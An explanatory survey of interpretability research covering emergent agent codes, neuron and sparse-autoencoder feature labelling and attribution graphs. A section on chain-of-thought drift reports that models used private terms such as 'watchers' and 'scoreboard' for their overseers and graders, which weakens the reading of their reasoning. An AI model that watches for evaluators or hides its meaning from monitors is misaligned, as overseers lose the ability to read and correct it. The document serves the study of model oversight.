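Later researchers have tried to translate codes without relying on the structure of the game. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) treats the agents' messages as text in an unknown language and trains a model to translate them into English without any examples of messages paired with English sentences. The translations were best when the game used pictures from different categories. Each run of a game produced its own code, so a dictionary for one pair of agents may be useless for another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) notes that such translators sometimes invent details, and a reader who sees only the fluent English cannot detect them.

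An invented code can still be hard to translate when paired examples are available. In *Neural Babel* (2025), a translator network trained on over 1.3 million message vectors, each paired with the logical rule it described. On new messages, it got 64% of individual words right, from a vocabulary of only 13 words. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) presents an algorithm that looks for rules in agents' messages instead of translating them.

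Agents that already know English may explain their own codes. In *GlossoGen* (2026), language models play a game in which one reports an environmental failure and another replies with a compressed procedure, using symbols such as P13. Sometimes an agent asks its partner what P13 means or tells it to spell the symbol out, and an annotator marks these requests. A reply gives the human reader a definition to start from, but someone still has to check that the agents use the symbol that way.

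### Facebook's negotiating bots

In the summer of 2017, many news stories claimed that Facebook had shut down two chatbots in alarm because they had invented a secret language. The bots came from *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper by Mike Lewis, Dhruv Batra and colleagues, which Facebook had published weeks earlier. Two agents had to divide books, hats and balls that each valued differently. They first learned to imitate human negotiations in English and then practised getting better deals.

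When both agents learned from this practice, they drifted away from normal English and produced lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they let only one agent learn while the other kept imitating people, and they continued to train the learner on human dialogues. The paper described both the problem and this solution. Batra, also one of Kottur's co-authors, objected publicly that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI.

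The odd lines may not have been much of a language either. Repeating "to me" could have stated a quantity, or it could have been a habit that didn't lower the score. An intervention test could help distinguish these possibilities by changing the number of repetitions and checking whether the other agent changed its offer.

### Ordinary words with unusual meanings

Recent language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train many of these models by rewarding correct final answers. As with the Facebook bots, such a reward does nothing to keep the reasoning in normal English.

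In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study that found strange vocabulary in this reasoning. Words such as "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared far more often than in ordinary web text, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*. Some unusual words had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers", for example, often meant human overseers. Others, including "illusions" and "overshadow", shifted in meaning and appeared in phrases such as "disclaim illusions". Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, read out a passage containing "lighten disclaim overshadow intangible" in an interview with 80,000 Hours to show how hard it is to tell what the model was doing.

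A new meaning can be harder to notice when the word is familiar and fits its sentence. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on earlier versions of o3, one of the models in the study. As training went on, the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to whatever might be checking or grading the model from outside the task. Spotting these terms took extensive manual review. GPT-5 uses "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. Someone who took the name literally could conclude that the model was wrong about who was testing it.

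### Whether anyone else can read it

Removing strange text can show whether it matters. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, found that models did considerably worse without the illegible parts of their reasoning. This is good evidence that those parts have some effect, but it doesn't show what they mean or whether every word matters. Jose suggests that they may contain a few useful words among useless ones, and that a strong reader might be able to pick out the useful ones.

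Commenters on the LessWrong post *the unintelligibility is ours* disagree about where the odd words come from. One sees them mostly as an accident of OpenAI's training, because models from many other developers write much closer to normal English. Another replies that those developers may have trained their models to keep the reasoning readable, so their models' output is weak evidence of what happens without such training. The same commenter thinks that o3's endless repetitions came mostly from its later safety training, whereas the shifts in meaning began earlier. The public evidence is too limited to settle this, since outsiders rarely know how a company trained its model.

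In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) ran a controlled experiment with three small models on school maths problems. They trained some copies of each model to imitate written solutions and others to earn a reward for correct answers. Other models then saw part of a trained copy's reasoning, without the question, and had to guess the answer it had given.

For Llama and Gemma, readers did worse with the reasoning of the reward-trained copies, even when Sullivan and Koller compared copies of similar accuracy. Qwen, which could solve many of the problems before training, showed almost no difference. The reward-trained copies of Llama and Gemma also had more trouble reading each other's reasoning than the imitation-trained copies did, which suggests that each changed in its own way. However, these copies solved only 23% and 12% of the problems, so some of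 their reasoning may have been hard to follow because it was muddled, not because its words had new meanings.

Developers can now score how readable a model's reasoning is, but a high score doesn't show that a reader has understood it correctly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility from 0 to 4, based on whether a person with the user's language skills could follow the reasoning. It scores completeness separately, so reasoning in a language the user can't read may include every necessary step but still be illegible. If a model used "scoreboard" to mean a hidden grader, its reasoning could get full marks for legibility, because a rater could follow every sentence while taking the word in its usual sense. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report on legibility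 but define it differently.

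## Labels for single neurons in image and language networks

A neuron produces just one number for each input, so a researcher has even less to read than with an agent's message. To label a neuron, people usually find the inputs that make this number largest and look for something those inputs share. Researchers originally did this by eye, but they began to automate it because a network can have hundreds of thousands of neurons.

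### Matching neurons to labelled pictures

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed an automatic method for labeling single neurons in convolutional networks, a common type of image network. Each neuron in these networks applies the same weights at every position in a picture. This produces an activation map, a coarse grid that shows where the neuron responds.

Bau and colleagues compared these maps with Broden, a collection of pictures with labels for scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so the collection records exactly where each lamp or leg is. The method has five steps:

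1. Run every picture through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture and mark the regions above the threshold.
4. For each concept in Broden, measure how well the marked regions match the regions with that label.
5. Give the neuron the label with the best match, as long as the score is above 0.04.

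The score in step 4 is the intersection over union (IoU). If M is the set of pixels that the neuron marks and L is the set of pixels with the label, across all the pictures, then:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

For example, suppose the pictures contain 10 million pixels, so a neuron marks about 50,000 of them. Lamps cover 40,000 pixels, and the neuron marks 10,000 of those. The union is 50,000 + 40,000 − 10,000 = 80,000, so the IoU is 10,000/80,000 = 0.125, and the neuron gets the label "lamp".

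A threshold of 0.04 is low. If lamps covered 54,000 pixels and 4,000 of them were among the 50,000 that the neuron marks, the IoU would be exactly 0.04, even though 92% of the neuron's area would contain no lamps. But for a very common concept, the IoU can fall below the threshold even when the label fits. If sky covers 2 million pixels and everything the neuron marks is sky, the IoU is only 50,000/2,000,000 = 0.025, so the neuron doesn't get the label. Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare whole networks, and they found that changing the threshold left the networks in the same order, but that doesn't make any particular neuron's label reliable.

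They also asked people to check the labels for AlexNet, an early image network, which they had trained to recognise places. Raters saw the 15 picture regions that activated a neuron most and said whether the label described most of them. Bau and colleagues report that raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages leave out neurons that people couldn't interpret consistently.

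The labels for the first layer were worse because its neurons respond to simple patterns. The method can only assign labels from Broden, which has few for such patterns. In a later layer, people labelled one neuron "windows" while the method labelled it "chequered", and the pictures alone don't show which is right.

Another experiment tested whether single neurons are worth labelling. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the coordinates of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the original neurons. The rotation loses no information, but the method found 80% fewer distinct concepts afterward. Concepts in this layer therefore tend to align with individual neurons.

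### Combinations, free text and longer lists

If a neuron responds to both lamps and candles, neither word alone fully describes what it detects. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas kept the IoU score but allowed labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. In the example above, suppose candles cover another 20,000 pixels and the neuron marks 15,000 of them. The label "lamp OR candle" covers 60,000 pixels and overlaps with the neuron on 25,000, so its IoU is 25,000/85,000 = 0.29, more than twice the score for "lamp".

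There are too many combinations to try, so the method uses a beam search. It starts with the best single concepts, adds one concept to each, keeps the highest-scoring combinations, and repeats this up to a fixed length. This can miss the best label, because a concept that scores poorly alone may be useful in a combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that always finds the label with the highest IoU.

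If the search for a label looks only at a neuron's strongest activations, even the best possible label covers only part of what the neuron does. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's activations into several ranges and found a label for each range.

Mu and Andreas also used their labels to change a network's behaviour in predictable ways, by inserting patches into pictures to activate particular neurons. This attack is crude, but it is better evidence for a label than overlap alone. They also applied their labelling method to a language task, using a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Some of its neurons responded to shallow cues, such as gender or how many words the two sentences share, and these neurons tended to be associated with worse performance.

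The combinations still use only words from Broden. MILAN, which Evan Hernandez, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues presented in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), removes this limit by writing free text. According to *DeViL* (2023), its training data contains over 50,000 human descriptions of neurons in several networks. For each neuron, people saw the 15 pictures that activated it most, with only the regions where it fired visible. When MILAN describes a new neuron, it searches for text that is much more likely for that neuron's regions than in general. This penalizes descriptions such as "objects", which would fit almost any neuron.

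MILAN describes neurons in free text, so it can name things that nobody thought to put on a list, but its descriptions are plainer than those people write. They average 2.7 tokens, compared with 4.5 for the human descriptions, and use about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600. A person described one neuron as "heads and balloons", and MILAN called it "Faces of things". MILAN's label leaves out the balloons, which may have been the more useful clue because they suggest that the neuron responds to round shapes.

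*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), by Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng, also loosens the limit by making the list easier to extend. It uses CLIP, a model that can score how well any text fits any picture, to score every word on the list against every picture in a collection. The method then records the neuron's average activation on each picture and chooses the word whose scores follow those activations most closely. Nobody has to outline objects by hand, so adding a word takes little work. The method still can't return a word that isn't on the list, and CLIP's mistakes can affect the label.

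### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They did this in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate the neuron, along with the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. It then writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
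2. A second model, the simulator, sees the explanation and some text but not the real activations. It predicts the activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

Suppose a neuron responds only to days of the week, but GPT-4 labels it "words about time". In the text "See you at noon Friday", the real activations are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The simulator also assigns some activation to "noon", predicting 0, 0, 0, 5 and 10. The correlation between the real and predicted activations is 0.875, even though the label is too broad.

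Most of the real scores were much lower. The average was 0.151, and in most layers the most common scores were close to 0. More than 1,000 neurons, well under 1% of the total, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the project that the "vast majority" of the explanations score poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons aren't very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

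The researchers also warned that a short explanation can't capture a neuron with complicated behaviour, and that some neurons may represent concepts that people have no words for. An explanation covers only what activates the neuron, not what the neuron does afterwards. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops could be causing later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. Because the score measures a correlation on a particular sample of text, even a high-scoring explanation could fail on other kinds of text.

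### One neuron, several meanings

Two years earlier, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google had found an example of that last problem. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), they studied BERT, an earlier language model, using sentences from four sources. BERT represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron.

The sentences that most activated neuron 221 had a different theme in each source of text. In questions from Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who had used only one source would probably have been confident in a label that failed on the others.

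To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the sets of sentences that scored highest along random directions, which mix all 768 numbers.

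Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly blame the shape of the space in which BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the furthest sentences in almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. Sentences from each source also occupy their own part of the space, so the furthest sentences differ from one source to the next. Annotators may also see patterns that aren't there.

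Examining each source separately is safer than combining them, which may not reveal the problem. In 62% of the comparisons between two sources, the activation ranges of the two top-ten lists didn't overlap. A combined top ten would then contain sentences from only one source and miss the other meaning.

The result for random directions seems to contradict the rotation experiment on AlexNet, but the two studies looked at different kinds of neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT's final output, which is similar to a residual stream, so there was less reason to expect its coordinates to be special. The neurons that GPT-4 labelled in GPT-2 XL are inside the layers, and each has its own activation function. The BERT study is a good reason to test labels on several kinds of text, but it doesn't show that the GPT-2 XL neurons are no better than random directions.

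### Errors in the best labels

Huang and colleagues tested a random 300 of GPT-4's best labels, the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had another language model write sentences containing 20 words or phrases that the label covered. They also found text that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered that text.

On average, the neuron fired on 64% of the examples its label covered, and the label covered only 50% of the text that made the neuron fire. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 when Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons, so GPT-4's labels did contain real information. But they were much less accurate than you would expect from a score of 0.8.

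Many of the mistakes would be hard to guess from the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "reflexive pronouns", fired on "themselves" but not "herself".

Among these 300 labels, GPT-4's score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score, so labels with higher GPT-4 scores were not more accurate. However, all of the GPT-4 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and it is hard to detect a relationship in such a narrow range. GPT-4's score may still separate decent labels from terrible ones.

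Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels could identify neurons that affect GPT-2 XL's answers. They chose tasks that depend on a particular concept, such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense or naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ran an intervention test on the neurons whose labels matched it best. They compared the results with those for neurons chosen at random and for neurons that responded to the relevant words in the test sentences and to little else.

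Neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels beat randomly chosen ones only on tasks involving numbers, and only slightly. Neurons chosen by their activations did much better than both. In the first layer, the best 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. So the layers did contain neurons that mattered for the tasks, but the labels were a poor way to find them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, which suggests that these concepts depend on many neurons.

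### Scores that miss bad labels

Inaccurate labels got high scores partly because of how Bills and colleagues chose their test passages. They used only ten for each neuron, five that activated it strongly and five random ones. EleutherAI, an AI research group, illustrates the problem with a unit that fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad, but it fits all five top passages. If 1% of all passages contain "stop" in some other context, there is only a 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% chance that at least one of them is among the five random passages. In the other 95% of cases, the score can't distinguish "stop" from the correct label.

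In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested whether 18 ways of scoring labels detect errors like this. They started with a correct label and made it worse in two ways. In the missing labels test, they removed about half of the inputs the label covered, which made it too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added random inputs until the label covered twice as many, which made it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

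The following example shows why many scores don't. Suppose a neuron fires on 10 out of 100,000 inputs, always with an activation of 1. The correct label covers exactly those 10. A narrow label covers only 5 of them, and a broad one covers all 10 plus 10 others.

| Score | Correct label | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of firing inputs that the label covers | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
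| AUC: how well the label separates firing inputs from others | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Precision: share of covered inputs on which the neuron fires | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Average activation on covered inputs minus the average on others | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy: share of all inputs on which label and neuron agree | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation over all inputs | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

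Recall and AUC don't penalise a label that is too broad, while precision and the difference in average activation don't penalise one that is too narrow. Accuracy misses both errors, because the label and the neuron agree on the huge number of inputs unrelated to either. The problem is worse for neurons that fire more rarely.

The real tests gave the same pattern. Only five of the 18 scores clearly passed: correlation, IoU, F1, cosine similarity (which measures the angle between the two lists of values) and AUPRC (which combines precision and recall across many thresholds). Correlation passed only when the inputs were a random sample, where it fell for a broad label in nearly 100% of cases. When half were top inputs, as in the GPT-4 study, it fell in only 60% of cases.

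The raters who checked the labels in *Network Dissection* also measured little more than recall. They saw only pictures that activated the neuron, so they would probably have accepted "animal" as a label for a neuron that fires only on dogs.

Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a score is good, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the scores on neurons with known meanings. In the last layer of an image classifier, for example, each neuron stands for one of the classes. The researchers measured how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation over a random sample did best, at 0.88, while correlation over a sample made up half of top inputs got 0.66. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that comparisons with known labels are limited to the final layer. Neurons in earlier layers, where labels would be most useful, have no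 known correct labels to compare against.

### Cheaper labels from trained explainers

The main alternative to better tests has been better labels. Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, labelled all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much newer model than GPT-2 (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024). Neurons in this model can have negative activations, so they gave each neuron one label for its most positive activations and one for its most negative.

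Choi and colleagues' main improvement was to generate many labels and keep the best. A small language model wrote 25 candidates for each neuron, and a simulator scored them. One neuron responded to fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". A candidate that listed these fragments scored 0.86, while "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01. They then trained the small model on the highest-scoring labels, so that it wrote better ones from the start. They also trained the simulator, which made it faster and more accurate. The process cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 in total.

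On 100 random neurons, the automatic labels scored an average of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels written by one of the researchers. The researcher could see the scores while revising but tried only about three labels per neuron, so part of the automatic method's advantage may have come from trying more labels.

A simulator trained on machine-written labels could also give them higher scores for reasons that people wouldn't recognise. To check this, Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simulator that had no such training. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the human ones, but the automatic labels still scored slightly higher. The automatic labels seem to be about as good as this expert's, at least by this measure.

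The measure has the same weakness as before. Choi and colleagues scored each label on 20 passages that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones, so strong activations made up an even larger share of the sample. They included the random passages to penalise broad labels, but five are too few to catch most such labels. When they used the labels to investigate the model's mistakes, they found neurons with labels about the Bible that were active in unrelated text. They concluded that precise labels matter in practice and that scoring should measure precision.

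### Neuron labels in 2026

Researchers are still proposing ways to label neurons, and the score they choose can affect which label looks best. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to suggest and refine labels for neurons in image networks. For one neuron, the two best labels were "hen" and "feather boa", with activation scores of 1.48 and 1.36. "Feathers", the obvious summary of the two, scored only 0.26.

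It is hard to tell which label is right. "Feathers" may be wrong, since the neuron could respond to something else that hens and feather boas share, such as a fluffy texture. Or the scoring may be biased towards specific labels. Some tests, including *CoSy* (2024), which *LINE* also uses, generate pictures from a label and measure how the neuron responds. Oikarinen and colleagues found that such tests favour labels that are too narrow. Pictures of hens can show that a neuron responds to hens, but not what else it responds to.

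A comparison in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) has the opposite bias. A language model reads a passage that activates a neuron and chooses the better of two descriptions. Under its instructions, a description should win if any of its themes fits the passage, and extra themes should not count against it. This makes sense for polysemantic neurons, because one passage can show only one of their meanings. However, adding random themes to a description could also improve its chance of winning.

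*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports several scores for each label. One is the neuron's average activation on pictures generated from the label. The paper acknowledges that this score can be high even if the neuron also responds to many other things. Another is the correlation, over real pictures, between the neuron's activation and a second model's estimate of how strongly the labelled concept is present. This correlation can reveal labels that are too broad or too narrow if the pictures are a fair sample and the second model recognises the concept reliably.

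## Labels for the features found by sparse autoencoders

One neuron often helps represent many concepts, so researchers also label the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rebuilds a model's activations from a dictionary of features, each with its own direction in activation space.

An SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. Let x be the activation vector at one layer. In simplified form, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, describe a basic SAE like this:

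a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder turns x into a longer list, a, which holds one activation for each feature. Most of these are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results, which gives x̂, an approximate copy of x. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|aᵢ|

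The first term is the squared distance between the copy and the original. The second is the sparsity term, which grows with the total activation of the features, and λ sets its weight. Another common design, Top-K, has no sparsity term and instead keeps only the K highest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.

Researchers hope that sparse features will be readable because most concepts are absent from most text. But a sparse autoencoder is trained only to copy the model's activations accurately while keeping the activation of its own features low. Its training objective does not take into account human words or how the model uses its activations.

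A tiny example shows the difference. Suppose the activation vector has two numbers, the first for how French a text is and the second for how much it resembles a recipe. An SAE with hand-picked weights has three features:

| Feature | Encoder computes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ − x₂ | (1, 0) |
| 2 | x₂ − 2x₁ | (0, 1) |
| 3 | x₁ + x₂ − 2 | (0.6, 0.8) |

A French news article has the vector (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −4 and 0, and the ReLU changes the −4 to 0, so only feature 1 is active. An English recipe, (0, 2), activates only feature 2. For a French recipe, (3, 4), the encoder computes −1, −2 and 5, so only feature 3 is active. The decoder then returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

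All three copies are perfect, so only the sparsity term matters. With λ = 0.1, the French recipe has a loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The SAE could also copy this recipe using feature 1 at strength 3 and feature 2 at strength 4. Many people would find that more natural, but the loss would be 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Training therefore favours the separate feature for French recipes. Someone who looked at the texts that activate feature 1 would probably label it "French", although it never fires on a French recipe.

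### Labelling features by the million

An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers use language models to label them, as they do for neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) found that these labels scored better than labels for several other kinds of unit. All the scores were much lower when the test used only random text and left out the text with the strongest activations, but the SAE features still scored higher than the other units.

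Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper open-source pipeline at EleutherAI. It has three steps:

1. Run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires.
2. Show a language model 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked, and ask it for a label.
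3. Give the label to a scorer, another language model, and test whether it can tell when the feature is active.

They estimate that labelling a million features this way costs $200. For the third step, they mainly use two prediction tests. In *detection*, the scorer reads a whole passage and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the feature fires on those tokens. Both tests cost less than a fifth as much as simulating every activation.

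Paulo and colleagues tested over 500 features from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. Half of the test passages activated the feature, so a scorer that guessed would be right about half the time. These are the median scores:

| Labels | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| For features of a trained SAE | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| For features of an SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
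| Assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The labels contain information, but a typical one still leads to the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Scores also depend on the details of the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) measures detection by AUC rather than the share of right answers, so detection scores from different papers may not be comparable.

Comparing the two tests can show what is wrong with a label. The label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. Its feature fires on phrases such as "is needed" and "is technically". When these words were marked, the scorer could match them to the label. But almost every passage contains a verb like this, so the label was little help in deciding which passages activate the feature.

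The choice of passages in the second step matters too. For one feature, the passages with the highest activations were all about buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects. The label based on them described that meaning and scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When the language model was given passages from the feature's whole range of activations, its label also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample made the label worse. The passages with the highest activations were clearly about food and leftovers, but the wider sample led to a vague label about prepositions and articles, and both scores dropped from 0.89 to below 0.6.

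### Labels based on what a feature does

All these labels describe the text that activates a feature. Paulo and colleagues also found features that are easier to describe by their effects, such as one that makes the model write words related to reputation. On average, features with lower fuzzing scores had slightly clearer effects on the output.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that a good label needs to cover both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. One of their example features activates mainly on text about business competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Only the two observations together suggest that the feature is for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

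VocabProj and TokenChange are two methods for finding a feature's effects. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each possible next token. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that the feature promotes most directly. TokenChange turns the feature up while the model reads 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most. With either method, a language model then writes a label from the list of tokens.

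To compare these labels with ordinary ones, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran two tests:

- In the input test, a language model uses the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five.
- In the output test, a judge reads three sets of text. The model wrote one with this feature turned up and the others with two random features turned up. The label passes if the judge can match it to the right set, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

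Labels based on activating text generally did better on the input test, and labels based on effects did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. But the input test is easy to pass, because the average only has to be slightly higher.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41 cases. In 23, the label based on effects was a more general version of the other, and in another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. A label can therefore pass both tests and still leave out much of what a feature does.

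Labels based on effects can also help researchers find prompts that activate "dead" features, which don't fire on any text in their collection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used these labels to generate prompts that activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the neuron layers. Many of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker followed by one token, so the features can fire but may never do so in ordinary writing.

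### Reading a feature from its weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use no text at all. They compute two lists for each feature directly from the weights of the model and the SAE: the input tokens that the encoder responds to most strongly, and the output tokens that the decoder promotes most. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

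A list like this is only useful if its tokens have something in common. Liu and Deng check whether the top tokens have similar spellings, whether the model represents them similarly, and whether a few tokens stand out from the rest. In the two Gemma 2 models they studied, averages of 24% and 26% of features passed all three checks for output tokens. These percentages depend on thresholds they chose, so the differences between layers are more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers had a coherent list of output tokens, but over half did in the last layer. The lists of input tokens showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that early features mostly recognise words and late ones mostly predict them.

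They then took 100 features with coherent output lists in each of several layers, switched each one off and measured the change in the score of its top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar-sized features without a coherent list. This result is partly expected, because removing a vector that raises a token's score should lower the score. But later layers could have compensated, and the experiment shows that they mostly didn't.

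A feature may still be important even if the list of tokens it promotes is not coherent. For instance, it can change which earlier words the model attends to without promoting any particular token, and a list of tokens cannot describe that effect.

### Labels from a direction alone

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to label a feature from its decoder direction alone. The model gets a fixed prompt asking for an explanation. At one layer, the researchers add the direction to the model's activations at certain positions in the prompt. The later layers, which they have trained for this task, then produce a short phrase as the label.

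For training, they used up to 48,000 features with labels from Neuronpedia, a public website about model internals. A judge then checked whether the model's labels for features not used in training agreed with Neuronpedia's. The best version, which used Gemma 3 27B and directions from layer 16, reached 52% agreement on a broad sample of features with reasonably reliable labels, up from 1.6% before training. Agreement was lower for directions from later layers, at 27% for layer 53, and was only about 5% for the smallest model at its latest layer.

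The main benefit of a verbalizer is that researchers can label the features of a new SAE without running it on millions of tokens and collecting examples for every feature, as they normally have to. It also works on dictionaries that were not part of its training. For a smaller SAE on the same layer, agreement was even higher, at 64%. Meng and colleagues could also translate directions from smaller models into the space of the 27B model, although agreement was only 18% for the 1B model and 33% for the 4B model.

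A label can match Neuronpedia's and still be wrong, because Neuronpedia's labels are guesses based on the text that activates each feature. Sometimes the verbalizer's label looks better. For example, Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer labels it "forever", the token with the highest activation in every example. But the verbalizer learned from Neuronpedia's labels, so it may have learned their mistakes.

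The verbalizer also produces a plausible phrase when there may be nothing to describe. When Meng and colleagues reversed the direction for "lessons learned", it wrote "lesson plan". They take such results as a sign that the verbalizer is sensitive to how meanings change with direction. However, a ReLU never gives a feature a negative activation, so the SAE never uses that reversed direction. A user who sees only the phrase cannot tell whether it describes something the SAE represents.

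### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known intervention test of feature labels is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), which studied Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had an internal step for "Texas", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

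They looked for this step with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influence which others on one prompt. They built it as follows:

1. They trained a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and together reproduce what the neurons in that layer and later layers add to it.
2. They used these features in place of the neurons, which gave them a substitute model.
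3. The substitute is imperfect, so for this prompt they added error terms that make up the difference at each layer. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from earlier ones, to those of the original model.
4. With these parts fixed, a feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. The researchers calculated each contribution and removed the unimportant ones.
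5. They read the activating texts and promoted tokens of the remaining features, labelled them by hand and grouped those with related labels.

In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate a group of features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate another group, which promotes the names of capitals. Together, the two groups activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains shortcuts that skip some of these steps.

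So far this describes only the substitute model. To test whether it also holds for the original Claude, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features there. They switched off the Texas group and added features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople".

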